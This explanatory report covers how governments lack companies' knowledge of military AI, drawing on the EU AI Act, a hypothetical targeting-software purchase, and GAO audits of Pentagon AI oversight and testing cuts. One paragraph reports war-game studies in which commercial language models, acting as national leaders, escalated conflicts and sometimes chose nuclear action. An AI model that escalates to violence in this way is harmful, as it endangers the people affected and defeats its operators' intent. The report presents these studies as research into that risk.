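# The knowledge gap between governments and AI companies, and its effect on governing military AI

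## What governing military AI requires and why companies know more

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from scheduling repairs and sorting intelligence to proposing targets. It includes autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets without a further human decision, and decision-support systems, which gather and rank information or suggest actions for a person to decide on. The US military was already using decision-support software in the early 1990s, when it planned the transport of people and supplies with the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. Since then, the makers of the technology have changed. A few private companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, now make the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, known as frontier models, and armed forces buy or rent them. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study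 group at the Belfer Center, found that private firms have the advantage at every stage of production, from designing chips to training models, and that governments increasingly rely on them for expertise as well as equipment.

Governing military AI means deciding whether an armed force may use a given system, how it must perform in tests first, who may operate it and for what, and what happens when it fails. Part of this is a legal duty. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions in attack. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states parties to check whether they can lawfully use a new weapon or method of warfare, a check known as legal review. The state keeps these duties whoever wrote the software, and it must answer for what its forces do with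 a system even if it cannot find out how the system behaves.

The knowledge gap is the difference between what companies know about the AI systems they build and what governments know about them.

### The parts of the gap

To govern military AI, a ministry needs engineers and statisticians who can read a supplier's test report and notice which figure is missing, as well as lawyers and officers who can talk to them. It also needs to know what data the company trained the particular system on, how the system scored in tests, which failures the company already knows of, and what changed in the last version. General expertise can't replace this information, because without the test records even a first-rate engineer is guessing.

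Computing power matters because testing a large model means running it many thousands of times under conditions the tester chooses. In 2025 companies most often released notable models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the company's own machines. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 45 such releases among the year's 95 notable models. A ministry that tests a model through an API may reveal its test questions to the company, and it can run only the tests the company permits. If the contract instead puts the model on the ministry's own servers, the ministry needs servers that can run it.

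Experience of building such systems is harder to define. People who have trained large models know which faults recur and which good scores to distrust, but they write little of this down.

A government can have any of these without the rest, and each gap needs a different remedy. Hiring experts does not give a government access to a company's files, and a contract clause that grants access does little for a ministry with nobody to read them. The ministry, in turn, knows the terrain, the enemy, its own rules of engagement and usually the results of its strikes, and the company may know none of this. How well a targeting system works depends on both sets of facts.

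### Knowledge without authority

A regulator can understand a system thoroughly and still have no power over it. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example. Article 2(3), in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes any AI system sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private firm. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* reports that negotiators settled the clause in the final stages of the talks between the EU institutions. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Neither reason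 concerns a lack of technical knowledge, so more expertise would not give the European Commission authority under the Act over a targeting system.

The exemption also disadvantages military buyers. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, leaving the military exemption unchanged but specifying what civilian firms must provide to each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments in full. When a firm turns another company's AI system into a "high-risk" product, such as software that screens job applicants, the original supplier must provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. Suppliers can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out such a conversion beforehand, and the amendments also postponed the high-risk rules. A defence ministry adapting a commercial model for targeting would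 want similar information and access, but the Act doesn't entitle it to either, so it has to bargain for them.

The boundary is unclear for products that serve both civil and military markets. A model that a company sells to hospitals and armies falls under the Act as a civil product, but the army's use of it does not. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, warned in Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that the line between the two is "increasingly blurred". The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* argued that civil rules affect armed forces despite the exemption, because they shape which products companies bring to market and therefore which tools a ministry can buy.

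Defence ministries are mostly in the opposite position to the Commission. They can refuse a system, cancel a contract or order troops to stop using a program, but they often don't know when to do so.

### One purchase, step by step

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) describes military procurement as a process that starts with a capability gap and proceeds through talks with industry, evaluation of proposals, testing and acceptance. It also treats procurement as one way states carry out their legal obligations. A hypothetical case can show who knows what at each stage and once the system is in use.

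Suppose the defence ministry of a mid-sized European country wants software that analyses drone video and lists vehicles likely to be enemy rocket launchers. An officer would then decide whether to strike. A defence contractor (the supplier) offers a system that runs on a frontier model from another company (the developer).

**Stating the need.** The ministry knows that its analysts take forty minutes to find a launcher that drives away after ten, but not what current software can do about this or whether more analysts and a faster radio link would work as well. The suppliers know what the software can do, but they also want to sell it. If officials take their requirements from a sales demonstration, the tender ends up describing one company's product and includes a phrase like "95 per cent accuracy" before anyone has asked how the company measured accuracy.

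When the ministry negotiates the contract, it has to foresee every question it will want to ask later. The contract should settle whether the ministry will see test results separately for each kind of terrain, whether the supplier must give notice before changing the model, who keeps the logs, whether the ministry may run its own tests and share the results with its allies, and whether it can take its data elsewhere if it changes supplier. The supplier's lawyers know what terms other customers have obtained, but the ministry's lawyers usually don't. Some of the answers have to come from the model's developer, which has no contract with the ministry. If the ministry leaves something out, it must buy it later from a company that knows how much switching would cost. This dependence is known as vendor lock-in.

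**Legal review.** States can disagree about whether software that only advises an officer counts as a method of warfare, so the ministry must first decide whether to review it. If it does, its lawyers need to know what the system treats as a sign of a launcher, how often it errs and in what weather, and whether the officer sees any measure of uncertainty beside each entry on the list. The supplier has the error rates, and the developer has whatever information exists about the training. Lawyers who have only the brochure will approve its description of the system, which may be wrong.

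Suppose a supplier's tests accurately show that its system finds 95 of every 100 launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles. In an area with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, the system would flag 95 launchers and 198 of the other 9,900 vehicles. The officer would get a list of 293 vehicles, about two-thirds of which are not launchers, even though the supplier could truthfully say that the system classifies 98 per cent of vehicles correctly.

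To predict this, someone has to combine the supplier's 2 per cent with the ministry's own estimate of how rare launchers are, which neither side can do alone. The 2 per cent also comes from desert footage, while this army expects to fight over farmland full of tractors and grain trailers. To measure the rate there, the ministry needs its own footage, people who can design a trial, and computers to run it on. Without them, it fields the system relying on the desert figure.

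**Use.** Suppose the ministry's trial on farmland confirms the 2 per cent, and the army puts the system into service with officers who know that two names in three are wrong. Beyond this average, they need to know whether low sun makes the system less accurate, and whether "confidence 0.9" means that nine such vehicles in ten are launchers or is only a score for ranking. The supplier's engineers can answer the second question and perhaps the first. After some months, the units know a good deal about the system that the supplier does not, especially if it runs on a classified network that the company cannot monitor. An officer who has been told none of this stops checking the names if ten in a row happen to be correct.

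The developer releases a better model and the supplier installs it. Scores on the supplier's desert footage go up, but on farmland the share of other vehicles wrongly flagged as launchers rises from 2 to 4 per cent. The system still finds 95 launchers, but it now also flags 396 other vehicles, so fewer than one in five of the vehicles it flags is a launcher. The developer knows what it changed and the supplier knows its own test scores, but only rerunning the ministry's farmland trial would reveal the rise in false flags. The ministry will do that only if it hears about the update and has kept the people and footage it needs. Meanwhile, its legal approval still refers to the version that was replaced.

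Suppose an army strikes a line of grain trailers and kills six people. Investigators want to know which version of the software was running, what video it received, what the officer saw on the screen, and whether other customers had reported the same mistake. The ministry has the strike order and the officer. The supplier may have the logs. The supplier or the developer holds reports from other armies under confidentiality agreements. If the investigators can't see those files, they will probably blame the officer, because the officer's decision is the only one with a complete record, and the fault will remain in the software. The ministry could have asked for most of the missing information in the contract.

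### Why companies know more

Money is the clearest reason that companies know more than governments. Stanford HAI put private investment in AI companies in 2025 at $344.7 billion worldwide, including $285.9 billion in the United States. It estimated that the US government spent about $20.5 billion on AI from 2013 to 2024, including about $5.9 billion in 2024. American private investment grew by 160 per cent in 2025, so it must have been about $110 billion in 2024, almost nineteen times what the government spent that year. The private figure counts money that investors put into firms, while the public figure counts money that agencies committed to grants and contracts, and public contract records leave out classified work. Correcting for these differences would not plausibly bring the two figures close.

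Very little of that public money was military. Most of the 2024 total was research grants, chiefly from the health and science agencies. The US Department of Defense accounted for about three-quarters of the $810 million in contracts and similar agreements and 2 per cent of the grants, or roughly $0.7 billion altogether. The ratio is also specific to the United States. In China, state "guidance funds" put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, money that the private figures don't include.

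Military spending on AI has since jumped. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched federal contracts for the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found $7.2 billion in firm commitments under contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. The contracts could grow to $91.8 billion if agencies use them in full, and the Pentagon accounts for 98.9 per cent of that ceiling. Their search method differs from Stanford's, so the two sets of figures cannot be read as one continuous series. The extra spending does not narrow the knowledge gap in proportion, because the money buys products, while the knowledge of how they were made stays with the company. Denford and his colleagues also found that agencies awarded a significant number of the contracts without competition, which they thought was probably because officials believed only one firm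 could do the work. Officials who cannot judge the technology have no good way to check that belief.

Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI. The builders named for that year are companies, universities and a non-profit institute; none is a government agency. The count comes from a database that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand, so it is not a complete count and would not include any secret government models. Industry also leads in computing power. Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Not all of that went on AI, but it is over seven times what the US government spent on AI in twelve years.

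Most new AI PhDs go to industry, where the money and computing power are. Stanford HAI's figures show that 62.75 per cent of those who graduated in the United States and Canada in 2024 went to industry, 31.59 per cent to universities and 1.96 per cent to government. Government's share amounted to nine people, up from two in 2021. Among graduates who took jobs in these three sectors, industry's share fell from 77 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent in 2024, but most of the growth in numbers went to universities and hardly any to government. New PhDs are a narrow measure of government expertise, because ministries also hire experienced engineers and train their existing staff, but they are the people most likely to know how the newest models work.

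Pay explains part of this. AI companies pay what it takes to keep researchers from joining rivals, often partly in shares, while civil services set pay by grade and length of service. Hiring rules may matter as much. American defence posts generally require citizenship and a security clearance, which can take months. In 2024, according to Stanford HAI, 55 per cent of US doctorates in AI software fields went to people who were not US residents, so a citizenship rule excludes more than half of these graduates regardless of pay.

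Trade secrecy keeps the information itself inside the companies. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and published it as open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the size of the training data or the length of training for several of the largest systems. Researchers at Fudan University, commenting on the Stanford report, noted that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they make public, fell from 58 to 40. Companies withhold these details mainly because rivals read what they publish, and in defence enemies may read it too. Afina (2023) accepted in *How to deal with military AI’s Oppenheimer moment* that some opacity in defence is understandable, but warned that too much puts firms beyond democratic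 control.

Public disclosures don't reliably show how much a large customer can learn in private, because a ministry may obtain information under a confidential contract that no outside researcher will see. How much it obtains depends on how much the company wants the sale, and the Pentagon can press harder than a small state can.

What a ministry has learned about AI models also goes out of date as companies release new ones. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, about one every nineteen days, while Google released 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. If acceptance tests and legal review take six months, a supplier building on OpenAI's models could have nine newer ones to choose from by the end. The worldwide count of notable models fell slightly, from 98 to 95, but the strain on a testing office comes from how often the company whose model it has just tested releases new ones.

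The Pentagon's dependence on outside engineers predates these recent causes. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces it back almost fifty years. During the Second World War, government planners set the terms on which industry made weapons, including prices, wages and the allocation of scarce materials. By the end of the 1970s, the government was handing technology development to private firms, and it did so faster over the next two decades. It gave up much of its own ability to produce and maintain weapons and to manage their purchase. Officials expected competition to bring quicker and cheaper innovation, but after the Cold War budgets shrank, the defence firms merged into a handful, and costs did not fall.

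Of the abilities the government gave up, managing purchases is the one the invented ministry needed most. AI therefore came to a department that had long bought its engineering judgment from outside. Toh and Mullins argue that because the US military now mostly rents AI, it has little capacity to control or oversee the models, algorithms and data flows behind its decisions. Their article is an opinion piece that promotes a remedy, rebuilding public capacity, especially over data. But their history explains what the investment figures do not explain, why the richest military in the world had so few of its own people to work on the problem when the investment began.

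The state also did not help build AI, as it had helped build the internet. The internet grew from ARPANET, a Defense Department project, and federal agencies and publicly funded universities designed its foundations. Private investors held back until they saw a market. Kim (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* that AI's commercial promise was visible early and a few technology firms already had the data and talent, so those firms built the technology's foundations before governments had begun to ask how to govern it.

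### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Governments developed nuclear weapons themselves. Private contractors ran some of the plants, but the state directed the research, owned the designs and employed or closely controlled the scientists. An official who had to judge whether a warhead was safe could ask its designers, who answered to the same government.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) add in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that an AI model is harder for an outsider to check than a nuclear missile. Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory. Their example is the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from the outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads, without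 help from the designers or access to the blueprints. No instrument can do the same for AI. Even with a complete copy of a model, an inspector cannot take a reading that settles whether it will misbehave in a crisis, so a state that had no part in building the model cannot make up for that by measuring it.

Governments still struggled to control nuclear weapons. Afina observes that arms control agreements have been extremely hard to negotiate even with stakes as concrete as those of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers knew all about their own weapons and could make informed decisions about them, but for decades many of those decisions were to build more.

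### What the developers do not know

AI companies do not have a full account of how their own models work, so governments cannot get one from them. According to Kim, frontier laboratories make their models larger, observe what emerges and adjust. Fujimoto and Benz write that interpretability research, which tries to work out from a model's internal calculations why it produces a given output, has not yet yielded evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

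War games illustrate the problem. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five commercial language models played national leaders who could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model worked out the consequences of each move. All five escalated the conflicts, although none of the companies had set out to build a model that would. Some escalations were sudden and hard to predict, and in rare runs most of the models chose violent or nuclear action. The experiment used early models and involved no real army, so it can't be used to estimate how often a current system would fail in service. A study the following year found similar behaviour in twelve later models, and better reasoning did not eliminate it.

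This changes what a government can usefully ask for. Some of the information it lacks is on file, such as test scores by terrain, the sources of the training data, complaints from other customers, and the record of changes. A contract or a law can require the developer to share these. Other questions have no known answer, such as why the invented system began to mistake grain trailers for launchers after its update. The developer may understand the error no better than the ministry does, and neither a disclosure clause nor engineers hired away from the developer will provide the explanation.

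The companies still have a large advantage. They can run experiments on the model's internals, compare it with its predecessors and draw on reports from millions of users. But anyone who tests a system can learn a good deal about how it behaves. Even if nobody knows why the false flags doubled, a ministry with its own footage can detect the increase and stop using the system over farmland until the number falls. When no explanation exists, a government can still test the system under the conditions in which it will be used, limit what it is permitted to do, monitor it after each change, or decide not to use it.

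Kim sees the regulation of genetically modified crops as a hopeful precedent. In the 1990s governments set rules for which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand, without trying to match the biotechnology firms' expertise. A state can require a developer to prove a product safe before selling it, even if the state understands the product less well than the developer does and the developer's own understanding is incomplete. The precedent applies only partly to military AI, because food regulators were not also customers who urgently wanted the crops. A defence ministry sets the standard, buys the system and then fights with it, and in Europe the AI Act gives no civil regulator the power to overrule it. The state also needs someone on its side who can judge the developer's proof and would notice, for example, that a system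 meant for farmland had been tested on desert footage.

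## The Pentagon's own oversight and testing staff

The Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, has wide authority over the AI systems its forces buy, but using that authority well requires staff who can judge suppliers' claims. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined several times how many such staff the Pentagon has and what they can do.

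### Who oversees military AI

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes AI policy for the whole department and provides training and tools. The military services and defence agencies, known as components, apply the policy to their own systems. The separate Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of major weapons, including any AI inside them.

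The CDAO replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which ran from 2018 to 2022. In GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, CDAO officials described two tasks for their Responsible AI Division: building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and streamlining the rules that slow its adoption. So the same small team both promotes the technology and checks it. The CDAO reported to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025, and now reports to a less senior official, the under secretary for research and engineering.

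On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Pentagon said the office's job was to get AI tools to troops "at speed and scale", and listed the Maven Smart System (see section 3) among the programmes it supports. The announcement did not mention oversight, though a press notice need not list every duty. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts wanted the renamed office to keep publishing the kind of information the CDAO used to provide.

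Each component has to find its own people for Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making military AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. Appointing or hiring Responsible AI leads was one of their first steps. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave every service chief and combatant commander thirty days to name an AI Integration Lead as well. These officers develop AI tools alongside new ways of fighting, but Hegseth did not assign them to check the tools.

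DOT&E is older and has a firmer basis in law. Congress created it in 1983, after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had failed its tests, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). By law the director reports to both the secretary and Congress. The services have their own test teams. DOT&E sets testing policy, oversees the major programmes and reports yearly on how they perform, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

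*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), defines operational testing as finding out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets its technical specification. For the invented ministry's launcher-spotting software, the supplier's desert score would be the specification and the trial over farmland would be the operational test.

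### How Responsible AI changed its meaning

The department adopted a set of ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In May 2021 the deputy secretary turned them into six priorities, or "tenets", and in 2022 officials broke these down into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. They wanted to restrain the use of AI, but they also reasoned that commanders who had grounds to trust a system would adopt it sooner.

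In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the present administration also calls the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy in which Hegseth "clarified" the term Responsible AI and set two requirements (Department of War, 2026). The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it must use models free of company usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. The two requirements deal with what a supplier may build into a model or forbid a customer to do with it, whereas the older programme dealt mainly with how a system behaves and how the department checks it.

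He did not withdraw the 2020 principles by name. He told the CDAO to align all existing AI policy with the strategy, and GAO was still tracking the 64 lines of effort nine months later. The older programme therefore still exists, at least formally, but the secretary has publicly redefined its name.

Elsewhere in the strategy, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that hold up fielding, along with contracting, hiring and data-sharing rules. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute. The Responsible AI programme rests on memos and strategy papers, so the board can presumably waive much of it. The board can't waive the operational testing that the law requires of major weapons, so DOT&E is harder to remove by internal order than the Responsible AI programme.

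The strategy also makes update speed a main criterion in buying models. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within thirty days of their public release. He argues that models improve so quickly that troops should not work with versions months or years old, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully behave as intended. He may well be right about office work. For a targeting aid, however, thirty days is little time to rerun a trial like the one that revealed the doubled false flags over farmland, and someone has to be available to run it.

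### The audit of October 2026

GAO conducted its Responsible AI audit from September 2024 to October 2026. It interviewed officials, examined CDAO records and surveyed ten components, each about one use of AI. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, the Special Operations and Cyber Commands, and three defence agencies that deal with intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction. GAO warned against applying the answers to the whole department because the sample was small.

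Officials at the CDAO, which has policy oversight of military AI, told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. They were still asking for information and thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt.

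The components are supposed to compare problems in the Responsible AI Working Council, created in 2021, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's audit, reports that officials from four components had run into problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan, and the Air Force, which was building its own oversight system, had difficulty getting information about other components' practices. The council now meets again, but no charter sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thought it could lapse a second time.

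A 2023 department memo authorised ten positions for the office, including one for an AI ethicist. The office had filled three of them by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office was restructuring after its move. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

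The 2022 plan left the work of examining each use of AI to the components. The three people on the central team could not have examined all 378 uses in any depth. Their job is to write guidance, build tools and share what one component has learned with the rest. When the team is short of staff, ten organisations solve the same problem separately, or some of them don't notice it.

The survey gives a glimpse of the components' own work. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or started to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. The answers about particular systems were less reassuring:

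- Four respondents said that no requirement for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use. The other seven said someone would.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.

A respondent who doesn't know about monitoring may have been the wrong person to ask, and some of the uses may carry little risk. All ten replied between 12 June and 14 August 2025, while the council was not meeting and before Hegseth's strategy. Their answers reflect a difficult period for the programme and can't show how the strategy has affected it since.

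A Marine Corps respondent to the survey said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where a force would run much of its targeting and intelligence software. An Air Force respondent said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The department can fix the Marine Corps problem by itself, but the Air Force lacks information that the companies hold, and hiring more staff would not supply it.

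GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the workforce needs of the Responsible AI Division. The Pentagon replied by email that it agreed with both recommendations. GAO lists both as open and has published no date by which the department will act.

### Counting the experts and learning from contracts

GAO had found a more basic problem three years earlier. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts required AI skills. Large employers normally identify their specialists by marking their posts with a code in personnel records. The department had listed AI work roles and named some occupations that do AI work, such as computer scientist, but it had not made anyone responsible for the remaining steps, including the coding, or set a timetable for them. It therefore could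 not reliably say how many AI experts it had or how many more it needed, even though developing an AI workforce had been one of its strategic aims since 2018.

GAO recommended that the department assign the job, set a timetable and align its personnel plans with its strategy. The Pentagon at first agreed only in part. In August 2024 it promised to code the posts by September 2026, if it got extra money, and to finish identifying the workforce by the end of March 2027. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further. GAO counted the third recommendation as partly met because a newer personnel plan included pilot programs for hiring AI specialists, though the department's plans still used different names for the same people. GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and the October audit recommended that Congress consider ordering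 the department to carry them out.

Without a count of the Pentagon's AI experts, arguments about the knowledge gap are harder to settle. The department may have more expertise than its critics suppose, scattered among laboratories and software units under other job titles. Even if it does, an officer who has to assess a supplier's test report can't look up which expert to call.

Purchasing has a similar weakness. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the purchases were the Pentagon's, and GAO picked them from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. The other nine belonged to the Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and to the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. GAO chose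 the 13 for variety, so they are not a representative sample.

In some cases GAO examined, an agency wrote a requirement and sought bids. In others, a company offered a product before the agency had stated any need for AI. Many officials now buy AI as a continuing service, so the supplier keeps running the system and their agency receives its outputs.

In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to use an online library to share what they learned from buying AI. Officials at all four agencies, including the Pentagon, told GAO that they were not prepared to do so because their policies did not require collecting these lessons. GAO said the agencies were failing to share information such as contract terms on data rights and testing requirements.

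The Pentagon's buyers can therefore know as little about other customers' terms as the invented ministry's lawyers did, even though those other customers are their own colleagues. A contracting officer who obtains test results by terrain, or notice of every model change, has shown that the supplier will agree to such terms. But an officer negotiating with the same company a year later may never hear of it, while the company's lawyers will remember both deals. GAO recommended that each agency require its staff to collect such lessons systematically, and all four agreed. This must be among the cheapest remedies GAO has proposed, since the department already has copies of its contracts.

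### The cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth limited DOT&E to 30 civilians and 15 military staff in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He gave the office seven days to issue dismissal notices and gave contracting officers seven days to end all contractor support. He put every senior executive in the office on leave and appointed the Navy's deputy for testing, Carroll Quade, to run it.

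Accounts of the size of the cut differ because some are based on authorised civilian posts and others on civilian and military staff. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, so a limit of 30 removed 76 per cent of them. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of the 126 were filled at the time. In May 2025 a defence official gave reporters a lower figure of 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The new ceiling of 45 people cut that total by just over half.

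GAO examined the consequences between January and June 2026, using staffing data and interviews with officials. The data in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) include this breakdown of authorised civilian posts:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
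| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89 of the 126 posts, and GAO's table does not account for the other 37. The later columns match the totals GAO reports elsewhere. They show a partial and uneven recovery, from 30 posts to 45. Ten of the 15 restored posts went to space and cyber. The land warfare team, which had 19 posts before the memo, got one back.

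Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation also closed the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. This was presumably the part of the office closest to AI, though GAO doesn't break the losses down by technology or say how many of the weapons that DOT&E oversees depend on AI.

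The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell at the same time, from 265 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 from fiscal 2021 to 2024. Some of the 92 dropped programmes had finished testing, and the department had cancelled or merged others. The office decided that still others no longer needed oversight.

Action officers, who each follow a set of weapon programmes and assess their testing, told GAO in interviews that they now had more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They pointed to a lack of expertise, particularly in electronic warfare. They thought this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with faults nobody had recorded.

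Staff also had difficulties besides the reduced headcount. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, manages DOT&E's test data under contract. When the department stopped that work, action officers had trouble reaching the data for about two months, just as they were taking over programmes from dismissed colleagues. They also had less office space secure enough for classified work. Lower-grade staff replaced the deputy directors, whose rank had been roughly equal to a two-star general's, and they have less standing when they tell a service that its weapon is not ready.

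Before the cuts the office had 265 programmes and 126 authorised civilian posts, or about 2.1 programmes per post, a rough measure of workload. The ratio rose to 5.8 with 173 programmes and 30 posts, and is now 3.8 with 45 posts. Even after this partial recovery in staffing, and with a third fewer programmes, the load per post is about four-fifths higher than before the cuts.

The result depends a good deal on which posts are counted. With only the warfare and cyber teams in GAO's table, leaving out the front office, the load rises from 3.7 programmes per post to 7.9, then falls to 4.7, about a quarter higher than at the start. Both calculations use authorised posts, some of which were vacant, and leave out military staff and contractors. According to POGO, contractors have historically filled gaps in the staff's expertise, so the office's real capacity may have dropped more steeply than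 either calculation suggests. Both calculations also count every programme equally, whether it is for an aircraft carrier or a truck. The length of the list depends partly on the number of staff, because a short-handed office has a reason to decide that a programme no longer needs watching.

An average also doesn't show whether the complaint about expertise is justified. An engineer with four familiar programmes may be less stretched than one with two in a field she has never worked in.

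### The department's case for the cuts

Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel* that the changes would remove duplication, return DOT&E to the role that Congress intended and place more trust in the services. Late delivery of weapons also endangers the soldiers who need them, and in November 2025 Hegseth explained his larger aim at the National War College: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

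GAO's own work partly supports him on speed. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports on a GAO audit, published that December, which found that testing problems contribute to delays in new weapons. GAO made 13 recommendations for involving testers earlier, when a programme is still choosing its strategy, and testing repeatedly as the design develops. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote that the department had not acted on any of the 13 by August 2026. Earlier and more frequent testing needs testers who are available from the start, and DOT&E now has fewer of them.

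The argument about duplication also has some merit. The services run their own tests, and GAO accepted that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Quade described working more closely with the services, drawing on data from every stage of a weapon's life and cutting repeated tests. But a service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon has reasons to want it to pass. Congress set up DOT&E so that someone without those reasons, who might report the same test differently, would look at the evidence.

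Returning the office strictly to its statutory role will leave it with the least oversight of the systems that the Pentagon fields fastest, because the law predates the department's faster ways of buying. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets programmes skip many of the usual steps to produce a working system quickly, and the statute doesn't explicitly place these programmes under DOT&E. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to watch more of them. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. Action officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing, but they named no programme that had done so. GAO has asked lawmakers to consider whether the law should cover middle-tier programmes.

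The savings are the weakest part of the case. $300 million a year comes to more than $3 million for each of the 96 civilian posts that Hegseth removed, so salaries could provide only a small share and the rest would have to come from contracts and other spending. He did not publish the internal study or explain how he arrived at 30 posts. Warren and Norcross, citing GAO's audit, say the department had still not provided a justification for the reorganisation by May 2026. It had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing. The department later restored 15 posts on top of the 30 Hegseth had allowed, which suggests that 30 were too few for the work.

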